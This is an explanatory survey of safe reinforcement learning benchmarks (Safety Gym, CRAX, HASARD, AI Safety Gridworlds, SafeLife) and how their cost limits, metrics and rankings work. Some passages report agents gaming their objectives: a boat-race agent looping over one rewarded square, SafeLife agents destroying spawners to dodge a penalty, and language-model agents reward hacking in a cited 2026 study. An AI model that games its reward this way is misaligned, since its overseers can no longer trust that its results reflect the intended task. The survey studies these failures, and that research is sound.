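Final return and final cost are the average totals per episode once training is over. They don't include any harm the agent did while learning. For that, Ray and colleagues recommend the *cost rate*, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps:

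$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{total steps during training}}$$

An agent that takes 25,000 hits in 10 million decisions has a cost rate of 0.0025. Multiplying this rate by the 2,048 decisions in a game gives an average of about 5.1 hits per game during training, which the designer can compare directly with the limit.

Goodall and Belardinelli report total violations in their Atari experiments instead of a cost rate. The two measures rank agents identically when runs are the same length, but a total makes a longer run look worse simply because it is longer. With a cost rate, thousands of safe episodes at the end of a very long run can make a dangerous start look mild. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this, and that an agent whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. They count all costs, not only those above the limit, because every harmful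 event is a risk.

The name is not standard, however. *BCPPO* uses "cost rate" to mean the average cost per step in a test episode, which does not measure harm during training.

Eckel and colleagues propose a measure of how long harm lasts, the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC). They divide the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in each episode by the length of the episode. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over batches. In their experiments, they calculate the EMCC separately for each third of training and use only the worst 10% of batches.

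In one task, the agent moves towards a target inside a forbidden circle, and some legal paths lead closer to the target. Two algorithms had the same cost rate, 0.11, but in the last third of training their EMCC values were 0.20 and 0.50. In the second algorithm's worst episodes, the agent stayed in the forbidden area for far longer stretches.

A low EMCC can also be misleading. A third algorithm had the lowest value, 0.19, because its agent took the shortest route through the forbidden area, but its final cost was 9, above the limit of 5. In an arcade game, the result also depends on how the software counts harmful events. If it records each collision in Freeway only once, costs are unlikely to occur for more than one step in a row, and EMCC provides almost no information. It suits lasting harms, such as standing on lava.

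### When one agent beats another

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that meets it. If two agents meet the limit and have trained for the same number of steps, one *dominates* the other when it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on at least one.

These invented results for Freeway use a limit of three hits per game:

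| Agent | Crossings | Hits after training | Average hits during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27 | 2 | 6 |
| Q | 25 | 1 | 7 |
| R | 29 | 2.5 | 8 |
| S | 32 | 12 | 14 |

S ranks last because it exceeds the limit. P dominates Q because it makes more crossings and took fewer hits during training. Q now takes fewer hits than P, but this doesn't affect their ranking because both are within the limit. Neither P nor R dominates the other, so choosing between them requires deciding how much two extra crossings are worth.

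The rule is harsh near the limit. An agent averaging 32 crossings and 3.1 hits would rank below one that never leaves the kerb. If hits are independent, an average based on 100 games has a standard error of about 0.17, so a measured 3.1 could easily be a true 2.9, which is within the limit. Researchers should report this uncertainty, and testing several limits would also be sensible. Tomilin and colleagues let users adjust the limit in *CRAX* to make a task harder or easier.

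Comparing algorithms across several games requires a common scale. Ray and colleagues divide each agent's return, excess cost and cost rate by the values for an agent trained with ordinary PPO. They count any cost below the limit as zero excess, so a low cost in one environment can't offset a cost above the limit in another.

### Safety scores that the agent never sees

All these measures are meant for agents whose training includes the cost. An evaluator can also keep the safety measure out of training and use it only for scoring. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this in a set of small puzzles. Each has a visible reward, which the agent learns from, and a *performance function*, which the agent never sees and which reflects what the designers want. The paper calls a puzzle a *specification problem* if the two differ, and a *robustness problem* if they are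 the same and the difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in a change of layout after training.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes a specification problem in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, and a hidden performance function deducts 10 for this. The quickest route gets a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a short detour gets 43 on both. An agent that maximises the visible reward therefore takes the quickest route, even though the detour has the higher hidden score.

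Another puzzle is a simplified version of the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The agent should sail laps, but it can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one rewarded square.

Leike and colleagues concede that this can seem unfair, because the agent never observes the hidden score. They argue that such situations are likely in real life and that some agents could cope, for example by learning from human preferences. The two standard agents they trained optimised the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score, as expected.

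The hidden score measures both safety and success at the task, so an agent that does nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. Not all the puzzles hide the safety information. In one, a robot on an island receives its distance from the water at every step and has to stay dry even while learning, which is much closer to a benchmark with a visible cost.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models text versions of the puzzles without explaining the goals. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two squares. Some failures came from not knowing the task. When another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, was told to complete laps, its hidden score in the race rose from −9 to 22, though the maximum is about 45. Training smaller models on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and the hidden score.

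They also found that Qwen3-235B-Thinking hadn't really earned its very good hidden score on a puzzle that tests whether an agent lets people switch it off. The model walked into the square that shuts it down because it mistook the square for an object to collect.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) measures side effects with a hidden score. The game is played on a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, following the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby are worth no points, and a careless agent destroys them.

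The safety score compares the board at the end of play to what it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Patterns keep changing, so the software runs both versions for another 1,000 steps and compares the average positions of the cells.

Wainwright and Eckersley rule out penalising the agent for damaging green cells. Real side effects are too numerous to list, so they want to know whether an agent can avoid them in general. Agents trained only on points caused 30 to 50% less damage as they learned to focus on their goals, but then stopped getting safer.

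Penalizing agents for every cell that differed from its starting state helped a little in static levels, but larger penalties made them stop pursuing their goals. In levels with *spawners*, which randomly create new cells, the penalty encouraged agents to destroy the spawners, because the new cells also counted as changes.

A visible cost tests whether a training method can get an agent to follow a written rule, while a hidden score tests whether the agent avoids harm that nobody has described to it. *TraCeS* (2025) falls between the two, since its agent sees neither the cost nor the limit, only occasional labels that indicate whether it has broken the limit yet.

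With a visible cost, the main danger is that the agent learns to exploit gaps in the rule. The agent that pauses after every left-right pair still dithers, but the rule doesn't count it. The agent can't learn to exploit a hidden score, but a bad result may only mean that it had no way of knowing what was wanted, and a good result may be an accident.

A hidden score also stops being hidden once researchers design agents around it. Giacobbe and Kroening's safety properties were a hidden test in 2021, but two years later Goodall and Belardinelli were training agents on some of the same labels.

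## Safety Gym and later continuous-control suites

The cost limit of 25 in many of these experiments goes back to Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that Ray and colleagues released in 2019. At each step, its agents set a number between −1 and 1 for every motor rather than choosing a joystick position, and the physics simulator MuJoCo computes how the robot and the objects around it move.

### Robots, tasks and layouts

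Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves on flat ground, with one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. Car has one control for each of its two driven wheels, so even driving straight takes both. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and is designed to stay upright and cover some ground even when it moves at random.

Each robot can do three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a marked area, and a new one then appears somewhere else. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit up. In Push, it has to get a box into the marked area. The reward for Goal, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* page, is a bonus for each arrival plus a small payment at every step:

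$$r_t = \beta\,(D_{\text{last}} - D_{\text{now}})$$

D is the distance to the goal, measured before and after the step, and β is a constant. Moving away reduces the total reward by as much as moving the same distance closer increases it, so a robot can't collect reward by driving back and forth.

Every pairing of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 contains nothing dangerous and lets researchers check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Levels 1 and 2 have costs, so there are 18 constrained environments.

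Safety Gym rearranges the objects at random before each episode of 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues were concerned that earlier benchmarks, including the Atari games, required little or no generalisation. With random layouts, a memorised route is useless, and the robot has to rely on its sensors, which include a simulated lidar with separate readings for each kind of object.

### When each element gives cost

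| Element | What it is | When it gives cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground that the robot can drive through | While the robot is inside it |
| Vase | A small block that stands for something fragile | When the robot touches or moves it |
| Pillar | A fixed obstacle | When the robot touches it |
| Wrong button | Any button that isn't lit up | When the robot presses it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around quickly | When the robot touches it |

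Pressing a wrong button normally incurs a cost, but no button incurs one for ten steps after a correct press, according to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation. Without this pause, a robot could incur a cost for still touching the button it had just correctly pressed.

Some objects carry no cost at level 1. In Goal, level 1 has eight hazards that incur costs and one vase that a robot can smash without incurring any. Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, all of which incur costs. Push has one pillar without a cost at level 1 and several with costs at level 2. In Button, every type of object can incur a cost from level 1, where Safety-Gymnasium lists four buttons, four gremlins and four hazards.

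Vases are the most complicated element. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_safety_gym* (2020) shows that Safety Gym has separate cost signals for touching a vase, displacing it and making it move. According to Safety-Gymnasium, level 2 of the Goal task uses the contact and velocity costs, so a vase that keeps sliding after a collision presumably keeps adding cost after the robot has left.

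The software reports a cost for each kind of element and a combined cost. In the benchmark tasks, the combined cost is 1 on any unsafe step and 0 otherwise, so a robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard gets a cost of 1, not 2. An episode's total cost is the number of unsafe steps, similar to the frame-by-frame count of collisions in Freeway. A robot that takes 20 steps to cross a hazard gets a cost of 20, which is most of a limit of 25. That limit allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode.

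Safety Gym itself doesn't set a limit. Ray and colleagues chose 25 for their own experiments, and later suites kept it.

### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. PPO and TRPO, an earlier algorithm that also keeps each new policy close to the last, trained on the reward alone. The other three, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, also took account of the cost limit. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, and Doggo for 100 million. They ran each algorithm in each environment with three random seeds.

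The table shows averages over all 18 environments at the end of training, as fractions of PPO's results. Excess cost is the amount above 25, and the cost rate covers all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

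Ray and colleagues included PPO and TRPO to show that the environments aren't "trivially" safe. If an agent trained only on reward kept its cost below the limit of 25, a constrained algorithm's safe result wouldn't show that the constraint had any effect. PPO and TRPO earned high returns by taking unsafe actions, and their costs were much higher at level 2 than at level 1. In a later test on Safety-Gymnasium's versions of the tasks, PPO's average cost with the Point robot on the Goal task was 48 at level 1 and 159 at level 2.

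The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but kept only a quarter to a third of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. CPO did worse under the rule that ranks any agent over the limit below every agent within it. This surprised the researchers, because the 2017 paper that introduced CPO had found the opposite, and Joshua Achiam was an author of both. They attribute the result to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new environments are harder than those in the earlier tests. They also left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 experiments had used, and tuned every algorithm by hand, so better tuning might have improved CPO's results.

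Results differ widely between robots, which the averages don't show. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return while almost meeting the cost limit. With Doggo, it earned 5%, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. Plain PPO learned to run with Doggo, so the difficulty is learning to walk and avoid things at the same time. Like the chicken that stays on the kerb, many of these "safe" agents avoid harm by making little attempt at the task.

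### Safety-Gymnasium and its contemporaries

Safety Gym depends on a Python interface to MuJoCo that stopped receiving updates after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on current software and enlarged it. It also returns the cost at every step as a separate output next to the reward, whereas Safety Gym puts the cost in the information field, as the Freeway wrapper does.

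The new suite adds two robots, an ant and a racing car, and a Circle task in which the robot earns reward for following a circle that runs partly outside the permitted area. In other tasks, several agents each control part of one body. In another set, two robot hands throw and catch a ball, and incur a cost whenever a joint in one forefinger bends more than 10 degrees either way.

The velocity tasks have become especially popular. They reward a robot more the faster it runs, but add a cost when it exceeds a speed limit, which is 2.62 metres per second for the ant. Unlike a hazard that a robot can drive around, the harm here is the same behaviour that earns the reward, as with punching monkeys in Kangaroo. PPO's ant earned 5,900 points with a cost of 944, which means it was speeding almost all the time. PPO-Lagrangian's ant earned 3,222 points with a cost of 5. Across six such tasks, PPO-Lagrangian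 reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%.

The navigation tasks, with their random layouts, were harder. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 14 of the 20 level 1 tasks and CPO in 8, which fits the 2019 result. But meeting the limit often meant earning little reward. On the five Button tasks, PPO-Lagrangian never earned more than 22% of PPO's reward.

Ji and colleagues also compared their own implementations of the algorithms with other people's, and the results differed greatly. In the Button task with Car, their version of FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, earned 4% of PPO's reward at 1.2 times the cost limit. The original code earned 53% at six times the limit, so a published FOCOPS result depends on which implementation was used.

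Safety Gym's visual input was limited to basic images of simple shapes. Safety-Gymnasium has more realistic scenes and can supply colour images with or without depth.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with robots such as drones and arms, seven tasks, including chasing and defending, and eight kinds of constraint. Gronauer (2022) built Bullet-Safety-Gym, a suite of 16 environments, on the free PyBullet engine. He has since archived the code and refers users to Safety-Gymnasium.

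### CRAX

*CRAX*, which Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, is the current state of this line of work. As of December 2026, no newer general suite appears to have replaced it, though there are specialised ones such as the piano-playing hands of *OmniPiano*. Some of its eight tasks descend from Safety-Gymnasium and others are new:

| Task | What the robot does | What gives cost | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
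|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaches targets | Hazards | 12 hazards become 20, some of them solid |
| Circle | Orbits a point | Leaving the arena, hazards | Smaller arena, two hazards |
| Push | Pushes a block to a target | Hazards | The target starts moving |
| Velocity | Runs forward | Speeding | The speed limit halves |
| Height | Moves forward | Rising above a set height | The height falls from 1.3 m to 1 m |
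| Pathway | Walks along a path | Stepping in hazards, falling | The largest gap between hazards shrinks from 6 m to 2 m |
| Lift | Walks on six legs | Putting down a restricted foot | Two restricted feet become four |
| Reach | Moves an arm to a target | Any part of the arm crossing a hazard | Four hazards become ten |

Tomilin and colleagues sort the costs into five types: hazards, speed, height, contact with the ground and boundaries. Some are graded, unlike the costs in Safety Gym. In Pathway, the cost of a misplaced foot is proportional to (1 − d/r)², where d is the foot's distance from the centre of the hazard and r is the hazard's radius. The cost is highest at the centre, falls to a quarter of that halfway to the edge, and is almost zero near the edge.

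The main advance of *CRAX* is speed. It runs thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. Tomilin and colleagues timed three tasks, and *CRAX* peaked at about a million steps a second on two of them and 340,000 on the third. These peaks are 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium on the same machine, although Safety-Gymnasium is faster with only a few copies. The full set of experiments took two weeks, compared with an estimated time of almost a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

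### Seven algorithms on 24 tasks

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe algorithms and plain PPO for 500 million steps on each of the 24 combinations of task and level, normally with ten seeds. The table shows in how many combinations each algorithm's average cost was below 25, and in how many it also had the highest reward among the algorithms below 25.

| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Safe | Best |
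|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with damped swings | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is too high | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Keeps each update small and within the limit | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

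No algorithm was best on every task. PPOLag met the cost limit most reliably but seldom earned much reward. The fixed penalty was safe on seven of the eight tasks at level 1, three at level 2 and two at level 3. Its weight stayed at 1 at every level, although the higher levels had more hazards and tighter limits.

An algorithm counts as unsafe here if its average cost is even slightly over the limit. On Goal at level 1, this makes both FOCOPS, with an average cost of 25.1, and PPO, with 100.4, unsafe. Algorithms that adjust a penalty tend to settle close to the limit, so whether they end up just above or below it is partly luck.

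PPO's results show weaknesses in both the tasks and the tuning. PPO doesn't use costs in training, yet it met the limit on Pathway at levels 1 and 2 and on Height at level 1. Ray and colleagues included unconstrained agents to check that they exceed the limit, and these three tasks fail that check. On Goal at level 3, P3O earned 56 points within the limit while PPO earned 25.7. The best policy without a limit must earn at least as much as the best policy with one, because any policy that meets the limit is also allowed without it. PPO must have trained badly on this task, so its reward isn't a reliable ceiling for the other algorithms.

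Tuning can also reverse the ranking. PPO-style algorithms have a setting that limits how much the policy changes in one update. On Push at level 1, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, compared with 50 for FOCOPS. The three algorithms' costs barely changed. The main comparison used 0.3, so FOCOPS may have done well there partly because it doesn't use this setting.

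On Velocity at level 1, PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all exceeded the limit during training but finished within it. P3O's average overshoot was larger than the limit. P3O generally learned fastest and did the most harm while learning.

### How many seeds a fair comparison needs

To measure how much luck affects these comparisons, Tomilin and colleagues ran every algorithm with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at level 1. They calculated the margin of error (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) as a percentage of the average score. It was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Further seeds helped much less. With ten, the margin was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where the agent never learns anything useful in some runs.

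With a margin of 40%, an algorithm that averages 100 points could plausibly have a true average between 60 and 140. Three seeds, the number used for the Safety Gym baselines, were too few to rank the algorithms. Using so few seeds can also make results look more reliable than they are. On Reach and Push, the margin was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

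Five seeds is therefore a sensible minimum, and ten is better for hard tasks, though the exact margins apply only to *CRAX*. The Atari results on shielding come from single runs, well below that minimum.

### Tighter limits

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agents adapted to the limit on every task. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased reward.

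For the best possible policies, the reward lost by tightening the limit from 25 to 15 is at least as large as the reward gained by loosening it from 25 to 35. Suppose an agent flips a coin before each episode to choose between the best policy for a limit of 15 and the best policy for 35. Its average cost is at most 25, and its average reward is halfway between the two policies' rewards. The best policy for a limit of 25 must earn at least that much. Trained agents are rarely the best possible, but these followed the same pattern. Reporting results at only one limit can therefore make safety seem to reduce reward by a little or a lot, depending on the limit.

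### Learning from pixels

Most results in *CRAX* come from agents that receive joint positions, speeds and lidar readings as numbers. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images from either a camera on the robot or an external one.

On five of the eight tasks, no algorithm learned a meaningful policy from images. PPO, which has no safety constraint, failed too, so the problem isn't specific to constrained algorithms. On Goal, Push and Circle, every algorithm earned less reward using the robot's own camera than using numerical observations, and even less using the outside camera. None learned to push the block using the outside camera. The constrained algorithms gave up reward and still didn't reliably meet the cost limit.

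The agents received one image at a time, whereas most Atari agents get four. This may have made the task harder than necessary, because a single image doesn't show motion.

Constrained training from images can work in other environments. HASARD reports that on the easiest level of its Doom tasks, PPOPID and P3O earned the highest rewards among the algorithms that kept to the default limit. But a Doom agent with the simplified controls only chooses where to go and what to do, while the humanoid in *CRAX* must coordinate 17 motors just to stay upright.

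## What arcade games and continuous control test differently

A benchmark can use a reward, a cost and a limit to score both a chicken crossing a road and a humanoid with 17 motors. But an agent needs different abilities for the two tasks, and some safety methods suit only one of them. This table compares Atari games with added costs to Safety Gym and its successors. It also includes *HASARD*, the suite based on Doom, which has features of both.

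| | Atari games with added costs | Safety Gym and its successors | *HASARD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Up to 18 joystick events | A real number for each motor | Button combinations, with continuous aiming as an option |
| Observations | Usually the screen | Usually positions, speeds and lidar | First-person images |
| Source of harm | Researchers label events in a finished game | Designers build hazards into the task | Designers build hazards into the task |
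| Layout | Nearly the same every time | Random in the navigation tasks | Random |
| Delay before harm | From none to hundreds of frames | Usually short | Short or long |
| Cost limit | None agreed | Usually 25 | 50 or 5, depending on the task |
| Baselines | Few, and hard to compare | The same algorithms in many papers | Six algorithms and a human player |

### Joysticks and motors

The type of action matters most for methods that step in when an agent is about to do something unsafe. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide these methods into three groups. *Replacement* swaps the unsafe action for a safe one, such as braking. *Masking* lets the agent choose only from safe actions. *Projection* finds the safe action closest to the one the agent wanted:

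$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}}\; \text{dist}(a, \hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat{a}) = 1$$

Here, a is the agent's chosen action, â is any possible alternative, and φ is a check that returns 1 if it can verify that â is safe in state s.

Suppose a robot sets its turning control to 0.2 and its driving control to 0.9, but any driving value above 0.4 would take it into a hazard. Projection lowers the driving control to 0.4 and leaves the turning control at 0.2. The robot still turns as intended but moves forward more slowly.

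Freeway allows no such compromise, because if moving up is unsafe, the program must either stay still or move down. In Seaquest, it's unclear whether firing is closer to moving up or to moving left. Krasowski and colleagues note that it may be impossible to define a distance between actions, especially discrete ones.

*CALE* (2024) gives Atari agents a continuous joystick, but the software converts the agent's three real numbers into the same 18 events as before. A small correction therefore tends either to have no effect or to trigger a different event. People originally played Pong and Breakout with a paddle, which is a continuous controller. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that ALE reduced the paddle to a few discrete moves, and that its newer continuous option doesn't yet cover paddles.

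Methods that rank actions are easier to use in arcade games than in continuous control. The shield that Giacobbe and Kroening built for Atari tries the agent's preferred action, then its second choice, and so on. Continuous motor commands don't form a list that a shield could work through in this way. A designer could create one by limiting each motor to three settings (backwards, off and forwards), but the number of combinations grows quickly, from 9 for Safety Gym's Point robot to 531,441 for the four-legged Doggo and about 129 million for a humanoid with 17 motors. Masking is also simpler with a joystick, because the program only has to delete the unsafe actions from a short list. Krasowski and colleagues had to develop their own formulation of masking for continuous actions.

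Replacement carries over most easily because it needs only one safe action to fall back on. Krasowski and colleagues tested all three approaches on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. These methods' guarantees require a trustworthy model of the machine, which most safe reinforcement learning doesn't have. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield also uses replacement but learns its model, so it can run in both Atari and Safety Gym but has no hard guarantee.

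### Fixed levels and random layouts

In a game without randomness, a sequence of moves that avoids every hazard once will do so every time. An agent could memorise such a sequence in Freeway and finish with a cost of zero without learning to recognise a car.

Sticky actions make exact sequences of actions unreliable, but the ledges in Montezuma's Revenge and the ladders in Kangaroo stay in the same places. An agent can still learn to jump at a particular place on the screen instead of learning to jump over gaps. Its low cost would then be weak evidence of how it would behave on a level it hadn't seen.

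Safety Gym's random layouts prevent this kind of memorising, so a low cost there is better evidence that the agent responds to the hazards themselves, though only to the kinds it has trained with. *JAXtari* makes a similar test possible for arcade games. Researchers could train an agent on the original game and measure its cost in versions with rearranged hazards, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

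Robots with lidar have the easier task in another respect, because learning from images is usually harder, as it was in *CRAX*. Part of the difficulty is telling objects apart. In one test on *HASARD*, Tomilin and colleagues gave each kind of object its own flat colour, and the agent's reward rose by 21% at a similar cost.

### Scores that already punish accidents

Delfosse and colleagues value Atari games for being free of "experimenter bias". But the games' professional developers wanted players to care about accidents, so in most games an accident costs the player a life. *Guardian* treats these life penalties as safety constraints and calls Atari an "ideal platform" for studying them, although a cost for lost lives adds little to what an agent already learns from the score.

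Safety Gym's designers deliberately put reward and cost in conflict. The quickest way to a goal often leads through a hazard, and hazards don't slow the robot down. Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier Atari work implicitly assumed that the highest-scoring policy would also be safe, but after switching to Safety Gym they wrote that this is "certainly not the case" there.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that Atari was originally preferred because it offers a richer set of constraints. This is reasonable, since keeping a gun cool, staying in bounds on a basketball court and surfacing for air call for quite different behaviour, while most costs in Safety Gym come from touching something.

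The two families also differ in how far ahead an agent must plan. A submarine's oxygen runs down over many seconds, and a bad throw in Bowling can't be undone. In Safety Gym, the robot incurs a cost on contact with a hazard, so it seldom has to plan as far ahead. But it has momentum, so at speed it may be unable to stop before reaching a hazard it has already detected.

### HASARD

*HASARD* combines the button presses of an arcade game with costs that its designers built in and a random layout for each episode. An episode lasts a minute, or 2,100 steps. The agent has a 90-degree view, so it can't see hazards beside or behind it.

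In Remedy Rush, the agent walks around collecting health items worth 1, 3 or 6 points. Harmful items lie among them, and picking one up adds 1 to the cost, which has a limit of 5. Level 1 starts with 30 of the smallest health items and 40 harmful items, while level 3 starts with 10 and 80. On levels 2 and 3, the lights also go out at regular intervals. The agent can then stand still, rely on memory or look for night-vision goggles, which stay visible in the dark.

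In Volcanic Venture, the agent jumps between platforms to collect items worth 1 point each. Each time step in the lava removes 1 point of health and adds 1 to the cost, so the cost limit of 50 per episode allows about 1.4 seconds of contact. Lava covers 60% of the floor on level 1 and 80% on level 3, where the platforms also change places and move up and down.

Tomilin and colleagues trained six algorithms for 500 million steps with five seeds each, and had a person play ten episodes of every task and level. The table gives average reward, then average cost.

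| | Remedy Rush, level 1 | Remedy Rush, level 3 | Volcanic Venture, level 1 | Volcanic Venture, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8 / 52.4 | 53.2 / 68.3 | 51.6 / 172.9 | 42.2 / 347.8 |
| PPOCost | 28.2 / 6.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 30.7 / 5.4 | 10.6 / 14.8 |
| PPOLag | 36.4 / 5.3 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 42.4 / 52.0 | 22.8 / 52.5 |
| PPOSauté | 20.5 / 9.2 | 1.2 / 3.5 | 32.7 / 62.0 | 18.9 / 246.8 |
| PPOPID | 38.2 / 4.9 | 13.5 / 5.1 | 45.2 / 50.5 | 25.8 / 49.0 |
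| P3O | 37.9 / 4.8 | 14.3 / 4.2 | 43.6 / 46.1 | 24.9 / 49.8 |
| Human | 51.0 / 5.7 | 36.9 / 4.2 | 57.1 / 46.0 | 35.3 / 49.8 |

On level 1 of Remedy Rush, PPOPID earned three-quarters as much reward as PPO, which ignores costs, and picked up less than a tenth as many harmful items. On level 3, it earned only a quarter as much reward as PPO. A human player earned almost three times as much as PPOPID on that level while staying within the cost limit, so safe policies could still improve a lot.

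Tomilin and colleagues say that people often did better on the harder levels through strategy rather than finer control. None of the algorithms learned to reliably fetch the goggles before collecting other items. In Armament Burden, the person dropped very heavy weapons far from the delivery zone, while the agents avoided picking them up. Neither fetching goggles nor dropping a weapon brings an immediate reward.

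The levels can also serve as a training curriculum. In Remedy Rush, an agent trained for 100 million steps on each level scored 18.8 on level 3, while one trained for all 300 million steps on level 3 scored 6.7. Both agents stayed within the cost limit.

PPOCost, which subtracts a fixed penalty, was very sensitive to the size of the penalty. In a separate test on level 1 of Remedy Rush, a penalty weight of 0.5 gave a reward of 57.0 and a cost of 23.1. A weight of 1 gave a reward of 18.3 and a cost of 6.0, with the agent still taking slightly too many harmful items. At a weight of 2, the agent collected almost nothing, so both reward and cost were almost zero.

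An absolute limit had much the same effect on PPOLag. Its reward fell to 1.2 in the strict version of Volcanic Venture, where touching lava ends the episode. PPOLag earned a substantial reward in only one of the six strict tasks, Precipice Plunge, where it learned to climb down the cave without falling.

The experiments so far used simplified controls, with 6 to 54 button combinations depending on the task. The full controls have 864 combinations and two continuous numbers for aiming. With the full controls, PPOLag still kept to the limits, but its reward fell from 36.4 to 25.0 in Remedy Rush and from 42.4 to 26.4 in Volcanic Venture. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continuous actions, because the full controls also add hundreds of button combinations.

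### Whether rankings of methods carry over

*HASARD* and *CRAX* have the same lead author, train for 500 million steps and have six algorithms in common, so their rankings are fairly easy to compare. *HASARD* has 18 combinations of task and level, and *CRAX* has 24. The table shows in how many combinations each algorithm met the cost limit, and in how many of those it also had the highest reward among the algorithms that met the limit.

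| Algorithm | *HASARD*, safe | *HASARD*, best | *CRAX*, safe | *CRAX*, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | 11 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | 3 | 0 | 23 | 2 |
| PPOSauté | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| PPOPID | 9 | 8 | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | 10 | 4 | 17 | 8 |

The best method was most often PPOPID in *HASARD* and P3O in *CRAX*. PPOLag almost always met the cost limit in *CRAX* but hardly ever did in *HASARD*.

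The second difference is smaller than it looks, because PPOLag and PPOPID mostly exceeded the limit by small amounts. In *HASARD*, PPOLag exceeded it in 15 combinations, but in 14 of them by less than 15%. PPOPID exceeded it in nine, each time by no more than 5%. P3O met the limit slightly more often than PPOPID, but on the hardest level of Precipice Plunge its cost was more than eight times the limit. Tomilin and colleagues have good reason to call PPOPID arguably the most effective method in *HASARD*, even though it met the limit in only half of the combinations.

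The change at the top of the ranking is harder to dismiss, but it may not come from the difference between games and robots. *HASARD* set PPO's limit on policy updates to 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the same change reordered the algorithms when Tomilin and colleagues tried it on one *CRAX* task. The agents in *HASARD* also learned from images and had a memory. But across the suites, PPO was usually unsafe, PPOSauté was unreliable, and PPOLag seldom earned the most reward.

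Goodall and Belardinelli provide the only close comparison that includes Atari. They compared their shield with a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3 on five Atari games, and then on three Safety Gym tasks in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*. The Safety Gym agents learned from images, with five seeds per task.

The shield needed a change for Safety Gym, where its returns varied widely from run to run. The researchers suspect that the task policy kept steering through a hazard while the safe policy kept braking, so their actions conflicted. They therefore added a penalty to train the task policy to account for costs too.

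With the simplest version of this penalty, the shielded agent had 43% to 63% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, but its return was 10% to 33% lower. In Atari, the shielded agent also had fewer violations in every game, but its scores were equal or higher. In a longer run on the easiest Safety Gym task, the shielded agent came close to the Lagrangian agent's return with two other versions of the penalty, so some of the loss may have been due to slower learning.

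This is still weak evidence. The same researchers designed the shield and ran both comparisons, and the Atari comparison used single runs against an untuned Lagrangian agent. Quint and colleagues also worked in both families, but with different learning algorithms in each. For CPO, FOCOPS and most other constrained algorithms, there is no Atari ranking to compare with the robot results. Good results in Safety Gym are therefore little evidence that a method will do well in an arcade game.

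### How far either family bears on real hazards

Tomilin and colleagues admit that an agent that excels at Doom would be nowhere near ready to drive a car. They defend games as a way to study how agents see, remember and decide without also having to solve how to control a complicated body. The human results support this view. The agents failed to fetch the goggles because they didn't plan ahead, and researchers didn't need more realistic physics to discover that.

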